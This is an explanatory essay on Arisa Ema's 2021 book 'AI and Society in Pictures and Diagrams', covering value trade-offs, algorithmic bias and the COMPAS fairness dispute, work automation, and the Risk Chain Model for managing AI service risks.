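# Arisa Ema's "AI and Society in Pictures and Diagrams" (2021)

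## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*AI and Society in Pictures and Diagrams* (絵と図でわかるAIと社会) is a Japanese book that introduces general readers to the social questions that artificial intelligence raises. Arisa Ema, who studies technology and society at the University of Tokyo, wrote it. Gijutsu-Hyoron published the 192-page book on 21 May 2021 in its "Illustrations and Diagrams" series. The subtitle means roughly "Engaging with Technology to Open the Future". Ema uses cartoons and diagrams to explain the issues, according to her summary of the book, the University of Tokyo's *Illustrations and diagrams AI To Shakai* (2021).

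According to the contents list, the book has seven chapters. Chapter 1 covers the kinds of society that AI might help bring about. Chapter 2 explains the basics of the technology, and Chapter 3 covers its weak points, including quality assurance and common sense. Chapter 4 is about social harms, Chapter 5 is about designing systems that people can live with, and Chapter 6 is about work, responsibility and military use. In Chapter 7, Ema returns to the futures from Chapter 1 and discusses what companies, developers and ordinary users can do about them. Short columns cover side topics such as the trolley problem and the handling of data during COVID-19.

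In machine learning, software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer has written. Training data are the examples it learns from. AI governance is the set of technical measures, design choices, rules and institutions that a society uses to steer AI. Ema's summary also includes people's perceptions.

### Ema and her earlier guide

Ema works in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. She came to AI through research on surveillance. In 2007 she won a University of Tokyo prize for a paper on a system that uses radio tags to watch over children. Her 2012 doctoral thesis dealt with the conflict between security and privacy, and with what the public thinks of surveillance technology.

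Ema turned to AI after a 2014 controversy about gender, set off by the cover of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal. She recalled the controversy in a 2020 interview with APF Canada, a foundation concerned with Canada's relations with Asia. In *To the Future of People and Information Technology*, an interview with Japan's science and technology agency (JST), she explains that she noticed then that people who build information technology and people who study its social effects had no place to meet. She and her colleagues therefore set up a study group that year, Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR). Its members visited a robot hotel and farms that used information technology. They also spent a year building trust among themselves, and Ema thinks the discussions would almost certainly have failed without it.

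When the picture book came out, she was an associate professor at the university's Institute for Future Initiatives and a visiting researcher at RIKEN, a national research institute. She also sat on the board of the Japan Deep Learning Association and had served on the Cabinet Office council that produced the government's 2019 principles for AI, according to her speaker's profile for the Tokyo Forum (2021). Since November 2023 she has been an associate professor at Tokyo College, another institute at the university.

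Ema is not a detached critic and does not pretend to be one. In an interview for the University of Tokyo's *A "general health practitioner" of AI and society* (2020), she compared herself to a general practitioner who refers people to one expert for technology and to others for law, policy or business. She also said she wanted to keep moving between the roles of outsider and insider.

Her previous book, *AI shakai no arukikata* ("A Traveler's Guide to the AI Society"; Ema, 2019), grew out of that go-between work. It sets out what each group expects and fears when it uses the word "AI", rather than settling on one definition. The first chapter covers engineers and the second science policy, followed by business and everyday use, and then philosophy, ethics and law. A short story about a group travelling through these communities runs between the chapters. In the afterword, Ema suggests another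 title, "AI community infiltration record: 2014-2018".

The 2021 book covers many of the same subjects but arranges them by topic. This suits newcomers, who want to know what a neural network is before learning which ministry is concerned about it. The earlier arrangement named the community that held each hope or fear about AI, and a primer arranged by topic probably loses some of that information. Chapter 1 partly makes up for the loss, because Ema opens with the disagreement about values before explaining the technology.

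### More than one future

Chapter 1 of 江間 (2021), *絵と図でわかるAIと社会* (江間 is Ema's surname), is titled 未来は複数ある, "there is more than one future", according to the National Diet Library's catalogue. In her own summary, Ema says that any picture of a future with AI involves value choices about the kind of society people want to live in. Her reasoning seems to be that people usually describe a future by its benefits, but the means by which a technology delivers a benefit often weaken something else people care about. This is a value trade-off, in which a use of AI that serves one social good weakens another. On this reasoning, anyone who welcomes a picture of such a future has ranked the two goods, knowingly or not. Because people rank them differently, the technology alone cannot determine which future is right.

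Ema's summary contains two such pairs. An environmentally conscious society, which is careful with energy, is also a "management society" that guides people's behaviour. (The phrase probably translates *kanri shakai*, a common Japanese term for a society under close administrative control.) A diverse society, where people find communities for their various interests, is also a homogenised one, where they meet few values other than their own. The library's abstract adds a third pair, surveillance and safety.

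The following cases are not from the book, but they show how one technology can produce both halves of a pair. For the environmental pair, an example is the smart grid, an electricity network that uses data to adjust itself. *Smart Grids and Ethics*, from the European research project SHERPA, describes sensors that measure the quality of the supply along the network and smart meters that measure consumption in people's houses. Software analyses the data to predict demand and match supply to it, and the results help the operator design incentives that change when and how much people consume. These incentives bring together the two societies in Ema's pair. When a household runs its washing machine at noon because electricity is cheaper then, it is saving energy, and the operator is steering its behaviour. Frequent meter readings can also show when a family gets up or goes on holiday, although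 the saving doesn't require that information.

The diverse and homogenised pair works differently, because diversity here describes the whole society and homogeneity describes what each person sees. Suppose a platform learns from each user's clicks what that user likes and then shows more of it. This matching helps someone with a rare hobby find the few hundred others who share it, which increases the number of thriving communities across society, but it also reduces the share of unfamiliar material in that person's feed. Still, Ema's claim that a diverse society is "simultaneously" a homogenised one is stronger than this mechanism supports. A person can belong to five communities that disagree with each other, and how far feeds actually narrow anyone's view needs to be measured.

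An early Japanese case of surveillance for safety is close to Ema's own student research. In 2004 Rikkyo, a private boys' school in Tokyo, was testing radio tags on its pupils. When a boy came in or left, a computer logged the time, a guard saw the entry on a screen and the parents received an e-mail, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. The principal, Tsukasa Tanaka, did not expect the tags to prevent crimes. They did offer an earlier warning that a child had not arrived, but only because the system recorded every child every day. *Japanese Risk Society*, a study of the country's use of information technology for safety, helps to explain why many people might accept this monitoring. It traces the public's anxiety to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground and a child murder case in Kobe in 1997. It also warns of "social sorting", in which organisations use data to put people into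 categories and treat them accordingly.

Showing AI's unwelcome side alongside its welcome one is useful because the news tends to cover only the welcome side. In an essay from the University of Tokyo (2022), a scholar of media and minorities observes that Japanese reporting on AI mostly focuses on convenience and novelty, such as drones that deliver to depopulated areas or face recognition that works through a mask. The scholar adds that digital technology can end isolation for marginalized people but can also reinforce the structures that exclude them.

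*人工知能（AI）と私たちの社会* ("Artificial Intelligence and Our Society"), Ema's 2025 slides for schools, turns the argument into an exercise. Ema lists the features of a supposedly desirable future: people are healthy and find purpose in their work, society is stable, and nobody is lonely, has secrets or feels jealousy. Ema then adds details, such as children who come out of bottles and a drug that removes unpleasant moods, before revealing that this is the world of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. The first list is accurate but leaves out how this future is achieved, and most people's judgement changes once they know.

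### AI as a mirror

The library's abstract also describes AI as a "mirror" that reflects society. Ema had used the image before, in a 2020 book chapter listed on her Tokyo College profile, "鏡としての人工知能" ("Artificial Intelligence as a Mirror"). The philosopher Shannon Vallor also uses the metaphor to explain what today's AI tools are and are not in *In a Mirror, Dimly*, a lecture on her book *The AI Mirror*.

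The image rests on a statistical point that Ema explained in *AIと社会* ("AI and Society"), a set of slides from November 2022, eighteen months after the book. Machine learning is based on statistics, so a system recognises and predicts on the assumption that the future will be like the past. If the past contains discrimination, the system's output will too. People who dislike the output should therefore look at the society that supplied the data as well as at the software. Ema made the same argument to APF Canada, noting that women made up only 13.8 per cent of the people who drew up Japan's AI principles. She said such biases are social issues and not specific to AI.

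Comparing AI to a mirror risks letting its makers blame society for its faults. Ema rejects that excuse in two places. Her Tokyo College profile names the designer's biases alongside society's, and her 2025 slides add that the mirror itself can be distorted. She asks her audience to search for or generate pictures of a "company president" and a "doctor" and compare the results with the real figures. In Japan, women were 8 per cent of company presidents in April 2020 and, on what seems the natural reading of her slide, 21.9 per cent of doctors at the end of the 2018 fiscal year. If a search returned pictures of a hundred presidents, eight women would match the real share, one or two would exaggerate a stereotype, and fifty would show a society that some people want but that does not exist yet.

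Ema asks what people should do when they find such a skew, and offers three answers: do nothing, bring the results at least into line with reality, or bring them into line with an ideal. Even an accurate mirror would not settle the question, because accuracy is only one of these options. The mirror metaphor also leaves out AI's effect on people, such as a child who sees only male presidents and may draw conclusions from that. Ema herself remarks that AI can multiply stereotypes, which is more than reflecting them. The chapters on social harms cover how skewed data produce unfair decisions in hiring or in court.

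### Can better design remove a trade-off?

Ema writes in her summary that the chapter presents "some examples of tradeoffs", and the general claim concerns visions of a whole society. The claim is much more plausible at that scale than for every use of AI, because a plan for everyone has to reach people who want different things. Software that tunes a factory's cooling, by contrast, saves electricity without guiding anyone's behaviour. One can always find some cost, if only the money that might have been spent elsewhere, but counting such costs would make the claim trivial, since it would then apply to any product.

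A harder objection is that good design can sometimes remove the need to choose between values such as privacy and a modern electricity grid. In *Nederland in ideeen*, the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven discusses a smart electricity meter that failed in the Dutch Senate over privacy. He argues that the designers had paid too little attention to moral objections from the outset, and that a truly smart meter would have met those objections in its design. A meter could, for example, work out the bill inside the house and send only the total, while the operator forecast demand from readings for a whole street. This would avoid much of the loss of privacy and still save energy.

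However, the smart grid would also still steer people's behaviour. A good engineer can get rid of the readings that reveal when a family is on holiday, because they are a by-product. But the grid saves energy by using prices to change what people do, so avoiding that steering requires another way to save energy, such as better insulation, rather than a better smart grid.

Surveillance and safety fall somewhere in between. Rikkyo chose radio tags partly because satellite tracking would have revealed too much about the pupils, as CBS News also reported. Recording a boy at the school gate is far less intrusive than tracking where he goes all afternoon, and the school could delete the record each evening. But the system has to record something to be able to warn anyone. The online case is also a little harder to fix than it looks. A platform can mix unfamiliar views into everyone's feed, but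 somebody has to choose those views, which again guides the user.

Even a successful redesign leaves open who gains from it. In the JST interview, Ema warned that if engineers optimise for today's values, disparities will grow and only a particular group may enjoy the benefits. In her 2022 slides, she asks for whom any "optimal solution" is optimal. The benefits and drawbacks of a trade-off often fall on different people, and an average that looks excellent can hide this.

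In the same slides, Ema cites the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is in use, and the technology is hard to control once it has spread. Van den Hoven's remedy therefore depends on someone seeing the objection while the meter is still being designed. That is a good reason to open a primer on AI with pictures of rival futures, before explaining how the machines learn.

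## How does the book explain unfair, intrusive and misleading AI?

Chapter 2 explains how machines learn. According to the contents list on the University of Tokyo's site, Ema begins with the technology and environment that support AI and with its history, including the "winter" when interest and funding fell sharply. She then covers what machine learning can do and how to make a machine learn, and ends with neural networks, deep learning and the branches of AI research.

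To build software that tells cats from dogs, people first label several thousand photographs. The software guesses at each one, compares its guess with the label and slightly adjusts its internal numbers so that the next guess is likely to be better. Developers then test it on new photographs. In a neural network, the internal numbers are the strengths of the connections between simple units arranged in layers, a design loosely inspired by the brain. Deep learning uses many layers. Nobody writes down what a cat looks like, and most of the problems in Chapters 3 and 4 stem from that.

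### Cooking, tasting and explaining

Chapter 3 opens with advice to think of building an AI system as cooking. The contents list gives only the heading, but the training data are probably the ingredients, the learning method the recipe, and testing the tasting of the dish. Ema also uses food in her 2025 slides for schools, where she puts "You are what you eat" beside the idea of AI as a mirror. The comparison helps beginners because they know that someone buys the ingredients and someone decides when the dish is ready to serve. A bad result from an AI system likewise has several possible causes, and there are people who could have prevented it.

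The comparison with cooking fails in one important way, because a cook who follows a recipe knows roughly what will come out and why, while a machine-learning system works out its own rule from data. This makes quality assurance, the chapter's next topic, harder than for ordinary software, where a tester can check each written rule against the customer's requirements. With machine learning, testers mostly have to judge the system by its results, and an average can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose developers test a face-recognition system on 1,000 photographs, of which only 50 show darker-skinned women. If it gets 20 of those 50 wrong and 10 of the other 950, it is right 97 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women.

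The chapter also has sections on common sense and on robustness, the ability of a system to keep working when its input changes a little. Software that has learned to read road signs from clean photographs may misread a sign with a sticker on it, because it matches patterns of pixels to "stop" without understanding what signs are for.

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand why a system gave its output. In her 2022 slides, Ema describes methods that show which part of an image or recording most influenced a decision. If such a method reveals that a wolf detector relies on snow in the background, an engineer knows to add pictures of wolves on grass. Ema thinks these methods help engineers repair a system and experts look for causes. She is less sure that they reassure anyone else. She suggests that people may feel at ease because someone will take responsibility and act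 if things go wrong, which an explanation doesn't guarantee.

### How bias gets in

Chapter 4 begins with the "case files" of a "lost detective AI", probably a pun on *meitantei*, Japanese for "great detective". Ema then discusses why problems arise, followed by data and algorithms. Her slides from 2022 and 2025 also contain "case files", about AI and discrimination. The book and slides probably share some cases, but the book's contents list doesn't name them.

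The slides describe three incidents. A chatbot that learned from comments on social media began to make discriminatory remarks, and its operator suspended it. Face recognition turned out to be less accurate for darker-skinned women, which led to limits on its use by the police and other public bodies. A hiring tool marked down applications that contained words connected with women, and its developer abandoned it. Ema names no companies, but the chatbot is recognisably Microsoft's Tay, from 2016, and the hiring tool is Amazon's.

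Ema's 2022 slides give a cause for each failure. Malicious users fed the chatbot abuse. The face-recognition system was trained on too few pictures of darker-skinned women. The hiring tool had little data on women because few women worked in technology. These causes need different fixes. Operators can filter what a chatbot learns from, and developers can collect more photographs, but companies cannot collect records of women the industry never hired.

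Ema's explanation of the hiring tool is incomplete. A shortage of data makes a system less accurate about a group, but it doesn't by itself lower that group's scores. If employers had hired the few female applicants at the same rate as the men, the tool wouldn't have penalized words associated with women. It must also have learned from records in which male applicants were more successful. Deleting each applicant's gender wouldn't have fixed this, since the tool could infer gender from mentions of a women's college or sports team.

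### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

Ema's most detailed teaching case is a quiz that appears in both sets of slides but not in the book's contents list. In the quiz, judges in an American state take into account software predictions of whether offenders will commit another crime, and Ema asks whether this is constitutional.

The software is COMPAS, from Northpointe, a company now called equivant. It rates people from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions, as the news organisation ProPublica explained in *Machine Bias*, the story Ema takes her figures from. But defendants have to say whether a parent ever went to prison. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that leaving out items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, makes the score less accurate.

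ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
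| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The journalists' case rests on the top two rows. The top row shows the false positive rate, which is the share of people who do not reoffend but were wrongly flagged as likely to. For black defendants it was almost double the rate for white defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias and pointed instead to "predictive parity", shown in the bottom row. On this measure, a score is fair if about the same share of flagged people reoffend whatever their race.

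Ema slightly misstates the company's measure in her 2025 slides. She describes it as concerning people with low scores who did not reoffend, but the company's argument is about people with high scores who did. In ProPublica's counts, 65 per cent of the black defendants with low scores and 71 per cent of the white ones did not reoffend, a slightly wider gap than in the bottom row of the table.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also criticised ProPublica's work, concluding that it used faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS is racially biased. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 per cent to 45.1 per cent. The error also affects the bottom row of the table, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates,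 so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

### Why the measures conflict

Both sides' arithmetic can be right at once, as an invented example shows. A tool assesses two groups of 100 people. In each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and it flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
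| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

This tool is fair by the company's measure but not by the journalists', because a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more of its members. The same proportion of flags is wrong in both groups, so group A gets more wrong flags, and they fall on a smaller number of harmless people.

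Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the general result with one equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The formula gives a false positive rate of 40 per cent for group A (1 × 2/3 × 0.6) and 10 per cent for group B (1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6). If the two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates have to differ.

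Setting a stricter threshold for group A would reduce false positives but make the tool miss more reoffenders. To bring the group's false positive rate down to 10 per cent, the tool could wrongly flag only 5 of the 50 members who don't reoffend. If 60 per cent of its flags must still be right, it could catch only seven or eight of the 50 reoffenders and would miss more than 40, compared with 8 of 20 in group B.

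The two measures conflict only when the groups reoffend at different rates and the prediction is imperfect. If the rates were equal, the same tool could satisfy both measures. If the tool never made a mistake, both false positive rates would be zero. COMPAS meets both conditions. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and the scores were often wrong. Ema's slides mention neither condition, so a reader could wrongly conclude that no system can be fair in both senses.

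### Must society choose?

Ema concludes that because no form of fairness satisfies both sides, society has to decide what counts as fair and build that into the technology. Where the two conditions hold, she is right that people can't make this choice by mathematics alone. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A court can use the equation to work out what it gives up with each measure, but it still has to judge whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or to release a dangerous one.

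The best measure also depends on the use. In 2022 slides, Ema distinguishes equal results for each group from an equal chance of correct classification, and notes that an equal chance can still produce unequal results. Chouldechova thinks equal results, in the sense of flagging the same share of each group, may suit hiring or university admissions but are hard to justify when predicting crime.

Besides choosing a measure, society can change what a high score leads to. Some US programmes use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. A wrong flag there gives someone help they didn't need, which is much less serious than a longer sentence. Society can also question the data. ProPublica, following the company's own definition, counted new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the recorded difference in reoffending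 comes from the police, and this error affects both measures.

Saying that "society" decides is also vague. In Wisconsin, the Department of Corrections selected COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, the company that made it kept the formula secret, and the state's highest court set limits only after a defendant complained.

### What the court decided

That defendant was Eric Loomis, and Ema's account of his case is less reliable than her account of fairness. Her 2025 slides present the dispute before the state supreme court as one about racial discrimination. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he gave three reasons why the score violated his right to due process, none of them about race: the company's secrecy stopped him from checking the score's accuracy, the score compared him with a group although he had a right to an individual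 sentence, and the tool took his gender into account. Ema's 2022 version is closer to the ruling because it includes the complaint that nobody could verify the system's reliability. Her emphasis on race may come from the next stage of the case, when Loomis petitioned the US Supreme Court and objected to the use of both gender and race, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

In the 2022 slides, Ema also puts ProPublica's table directly under the question about the state court. The figures describe people awaiting trial in Florida, while Loomis was awaiting sentence in Wisconsin. At a later hearing, his expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

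The complaint about gender would make a good quiz of its own. ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men. The company behind COMPAS sells a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. A tool that ignores gender therefore exaggerates women's risk, which is unfair to them. A tool that accounts for gender is also unfair, because it gives different scores to a man and a woman with the same record.

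Ema gets the outcome right. Her answer to the quiz is that the system is constitutional, provided that a human makes the final decision based on all the evidence and that users are warned about racial skew. All seven justices agreed on the result, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). They allowed the score within "limitations and cautions" and upheld the sentence because the score had not determined it. The ruling included a caution about race, but Ema presents as established fact what the justices described as a concern. They wrote that ProPublica's analysis and others "raise concerns" about how the tool's risk factors correlate with race, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*.

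A risk score can influence a sentence even when a judge makes the final decision. The judge who sentenced Loomis cited the score in ruling out probation, although the report containing it included a warning against using scores to decide on prison. He later said that the sentence would have been the same without it. *Machine Bias* describes another Wisconsin case, in which the score seems to have made a difference. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and the two sides had agreed on a deal. Judge James Babler saw the scores, overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, Babler cut the term to 18 months and said that he would probably have given that sentence without the score. By his account, the score had probably added six months, although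 it was only one consideration. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, argues that the Loomis ruling failed to protect due process.

Still, without a score, a judge must rely on unaided opinion, and Ema reminds pupils that humans can be black boxes too. She adds that in some cases a machine keeps out a person's assumptions and private feelings. Keeping the formula secret loses part of that advantage. Loomis could not examine COMPAS's calculations because the company treated them as a trade secret, and better methods for explaining neural networks would not have changed that.

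### Profiling, privacy and fragmentation

The "P" in COMPAS stands for profiling, which is the next topic in Chapter 4. Profiling means inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour from data about them. It is intrusive in a way that older ideas of privacy don't capture well, because it can reveal things the person never disclosed. For example, a shopper who uses a loyalty card agrees to a record of her purchases, but the shop might work out from unscented soap and vitamins that she is pregnant, without her telling anyone or the shop stealing anything from her.

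Ema's 2022 slides list privacy violations and systems that steer people as risks to dignity, separate from financial risks and risks to life. Grouping the two makes sense because a profile is mostly useful for acting on the person it describes. The book covers privacy in the same section as the protection of identity. This suits AI because a face or voice identifies someone and, unlike a password, is very hard to change after a leak.

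The sections on social fragmentation and on fakes and hate speech come between those on profiling and privacy. This order suggests a causal chain, although the contents list doesn't make one explicit. If platforms use profiles to narrow what each user sees, a false or hateful post may circulate mainly among people inclined to believe it, and people who would object may not see it.

### Fakes before and after ChatGPT

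The book came out eighteen months before ChatGPT, and its table of contents is still relevant. Chapter 3 has consecutive sections on generation, transfer learning and the "democratization" of AI. In transfer learning, developers adapt a model trained for one task to another, which takes much less new data. Democratization presumably means that people without specialist training can use the tools. Together, these three developments explain much about the chatbots and image generators that followed. In her summary for the University of Tokyo, Ema also warns that people can misuse generated images and sounds to spread misinformation.

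That warning is about people who set out to deceive. The contents list and summary don't mention the more ordinary problem of chatbots producing fluent but wrong text without anyone meaning to mislead. Ema discusses this in her 2025 slides, where she quotes the common advice to be careful because AI doesn't give correct information. She asks whether a human would have judged correctly and why people are less forgiving of machines. One answer is that a person who gives bad advice usually has a reputation to lose.

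Even in politics, not all AI-generated videos are deceptive. A campaign could use AI to invent a speech that an opponent never gave, but it could also use AI to replace stock footage, which would mislead hardly anyone. The word "fake" is too broad to distinguish these uses, and without a label, viewers may not be able to tell which one they are watching.

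## How does the book treat work, responsibility and governance?

According to the University of Tokyo's contents list, Chapter 6 begins with living and working with AI, then covers the tasks that make up work and which of them to entrust to machines. A hotel cleaner, for example, vacuums corridors, makes beds, notices a dripping tap and hands in lost property. A machine that vacuums takes over only part of that job. When people think in terms of tasks, they decide which ones to hand over instead of predicting whether robots will replace cleaners.

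### Two hotels

Ema had already set out this reasoning in *Tasks and Values* (2018), an essay comparing two Japanese hotels. The Hen-na Hotel, at a theme park in Nagasaki Prefecture, uses robots for reception, concierge work, entertainment and some of the cleaning. In a talk the same year, *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots*, Ema said the hotel had hoped to need fewer human cleaners. But a guest who finds a single hair will complain, so people still clean the rooms while robots clean the corridors. Someone also has to maintain the robots, and Ema suggests that "cleaning" may one day mean cleaning the robot.

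Kagaya, a luxury inn in Ishikawa Prefecture, uses machines only behind the scenes. Its staff used to carry every meal to the guests' rooms, which was heavy work. An automatic system now moves the food so that the staff can concentrate on the guests. At the Hen-na Hotel, by contrast, people support the robots. Ema concludes that a company should first decide what it wants to offer its customers and employees, and that copying a competitor's robots won't work.

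The essay also calls the fear that AI will take human jobs "misplaced", but the Hen-na Hotel is an awkward example for that claim because its robots reduced the number of jobs, as Ema acknowledged in the talk. She writes that they cut the staff to about a third of what it would otherwise be, but in the talk she said that the hotel had cut its employees "by a third". If the hotel would otherwise need 30 people, it would have 10 by the essay's figure and 20 by the talk's.

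### Are jobs lost or rearranged?

A heading in Ema's 2019 guide reads "Works are not taken, it's a creative rearrangement of tasks". Forecasts are less alarming when they count tasks, as Isamu Yamamoto, an economist at Keio University, explains in *ＡＩと雇用（下）* (2019) ("AI and Employment, Part 2"). A well-known Oxford study found that AI could technically replace about half of all occupations, but it assumed that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. When OECD researchers used data on what individual workers do, the share at risk fell to about 10 per cent. Yamamoto adds that both figures concern what is technically possible, and that employers will also consider the price.

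However, rearranging tasks can put people out of work. Suppose ten clerks each spend 30 per cent of their time entering data, and software takes over that task. The remaining work needs only seven clerks. No occupation has disappeared, but three people may have to leave unless the firm attracts more customers or finds something else for them to do.

A firm could also avoid dismissals by hiring fewer beginners. A graduate who can't find a job would not call that change a rearrangement, though people who already have one might. Young people learn a profession by doing its simpler tasks, so handing those to software could leave a firm short of experienced staff later.

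In her essay, Ema is more cautious about working conditions than about the number of jobs. She wants society to provide a safety net and the choice of not using AI. She also expects suffering at work to grow until each worker can refuse technology that feels invasive or too controlling. A worker who refuses alone won't achieve much if the employer can replace them, so the right to refuse would need support from a union or the law.

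### Why responsibility is hard to assign

Matsumoto and Ema (2020) write in *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* that in Japan, separate organisations often collect the data, build the model and run the service, which makes faults harder to deal with. A company like Google can do all three itself, so it can deal with a fault wherever it starts.

Suppose a bank's loan software turns down reliable borrowers. The data supplier says its records were accurate, the developer says it built what the bank ordered, the bank says it trusted the developer's tests, and the loan officer says the decisions followed the software's recommendations. All four may be telling the truth. The fault could lie in how their work fits together, which none of them was responsible for checking.

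The parties may not share a vocabulary. Matsumoto and Ema note that Japan's guidelines treat explainability as part of transparency, while Singapore's list the two separately. They also distinguish interpretability, the system's ability to output the basis for its decision, from understandability, a person's ability to follow that basis. A developer can supply interpretability, but the service provider has to take care of understandability.

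### The Risk Chain Model

Matsumoto and Ema's answer is the Risk Chain Model, or RCModel, the subject of one of the book's columns. It sorts the things that can go wrong into three layers. The AI system includes the model, its data and the computers it runs on. The service provider's layer covers its code of conduct, its operations and its communication with users. The user's layer covers what the people operating the service understand, what they do and the conditions they work in. The method has five steps:

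1. List the risk factors, such as biased data or poor record-keeping, and place each in a layer.
2. Imagine how this particular service could do harm, and rank these scenarios by likelihood and impact.
3. For each important scenario, pick out the factors that contribute to it.
4. Connect those factors in the order in which they come into play. The resulting line is the risk chain.
5. Choose controls along the chain, preferring those that are effective, affordable and easy to manage.

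The authors borrow the idea of combining several imperfect checks from safety engineering and accounting. To catch invented sales, for example, a company can check the customer's credit when it takes the order, confirm that the goods exist at delivery, have the customer inspect them, and later confirm the amount owed. If three checks each miss 20 per cent of problems and fail independently, together they miss 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

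### A hiring system, step by step

Matsumoto and Ema demonstrate the method on an invented global firm, Company A. Its AI department trains a system on past application forms and their results. For each new form, the system gives a recruiter a pass or fail and highlights the keywords that influenced it. The recruiter makes the decision, and the head of personnel approves it. The company updates the model daily with the new results, unless the updated version scores below 70 per cent in testing.

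The authors list seven scenarios. In the first, the system makes wrong predictions about people of a particular country, region, race, gender or age. In another, recruiters depend on the system so heavily that they miss its mistakes. An employee might also run forms through it repeatedly to find phrases that almost always pass, then sell those phrases to recruitment agents. In another scenario, a change in punctuation might reverse a result.

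For this scenario, they look for failures in preventing the unfairness, detecting it and responding to it. They draw a chain of eleven factors, from the data to the recruiter's final decision.

| Layer | What can go wrong | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Unbalanced data; biased predictions; no visible reasons; no records | Balance men and women in the data; leave out gender and nationality; show which features mattered; keep results for each group |
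| Service provider | No common standard of fairness; silence about known biases; no agreement with recruiters | Circulate a list of fairness concerns; disclose the biases; agree on expected accuracy and on who decides |
| User | Too much trust in the system; ignorance of its biases; unclear authority; an unfair final decision | Avoid excessive reliance; check the stated accuracy; name the person with the final say; look for discrimination before deciding |

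Drawing the chain is better than ticking off the same controls on a checklist because it shows how the layers depend on each other. If the AI department keeps no results for each group, the provider doesn't know that the system marks women down and can't warn the recruiters, who then don't know what to look for. One missing record therefore disables several later checks, and the 0.8 per cent in the earlier calculation would be far too optimistic.

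Some of the controls are weak. Leaving out gender doesn't stop a system from inferring it from other details, as with the hiring tool in Ema's "case files". The company also judges the system by its precision, the share of applicants the AI passes who later receive a job offer, and expects 70 per cent. Suppose the AI passes 100 of 1,000 applicants and 70 get offers. Its precision is 70 per cent whether it rejected 30 suitable applicants or 300, even if most of them were women. Matsumoto and Ema acknowledge that the company lacks data on whom it has wrongly screened out. Interviewing a random sample of the rejected applicants would supply some of it.

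The example also avoids the problem that prompted the method. Company A's own departments supply the data, build the model and run the service, so its top management can settle disputes between them. Separate companies would have to negotiate over who pays for each control and who may see the records. The "users" are the recruiters, and the rejected applicants, who suffer from a mistake, have no layer of their own.

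### Later versions and trials

A month after the book came out, the university's Institute for Future Initiatives published a revised method, the *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0* (2021). Users now begin by defining the service's values and objectives, and finish by assigning each party a role. In the guide's hiring example, the objectives include maintaining the standard of recruits, cutting costs and recruiting fairly. These can conflict, so the company has to set priorities before it looks for risks, much as Ema asks readers to do with visions of the future in Chapter 1. The guide has sixteen scenarios for hiring, up from seven in 2020, and names the department that should carry out each control.

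People still have to imagine the scenarios, so a diagram can't show a danger that nobody in the discussion has thought of. Matsumoto and Ema recommend studying past incidents and bringing together people from technology, law and sales. They left for future work a proper procedure for these discussions, ways to prepare for unexpected risks, and outside evaluation of AI in fields such as medicine and transport. For *Classification of "Values and objectives" and "Risk scenario" of AI Services*, they discussed 30 uses of AI with experts and classified the scenarios, which later groups can use as a starting point.

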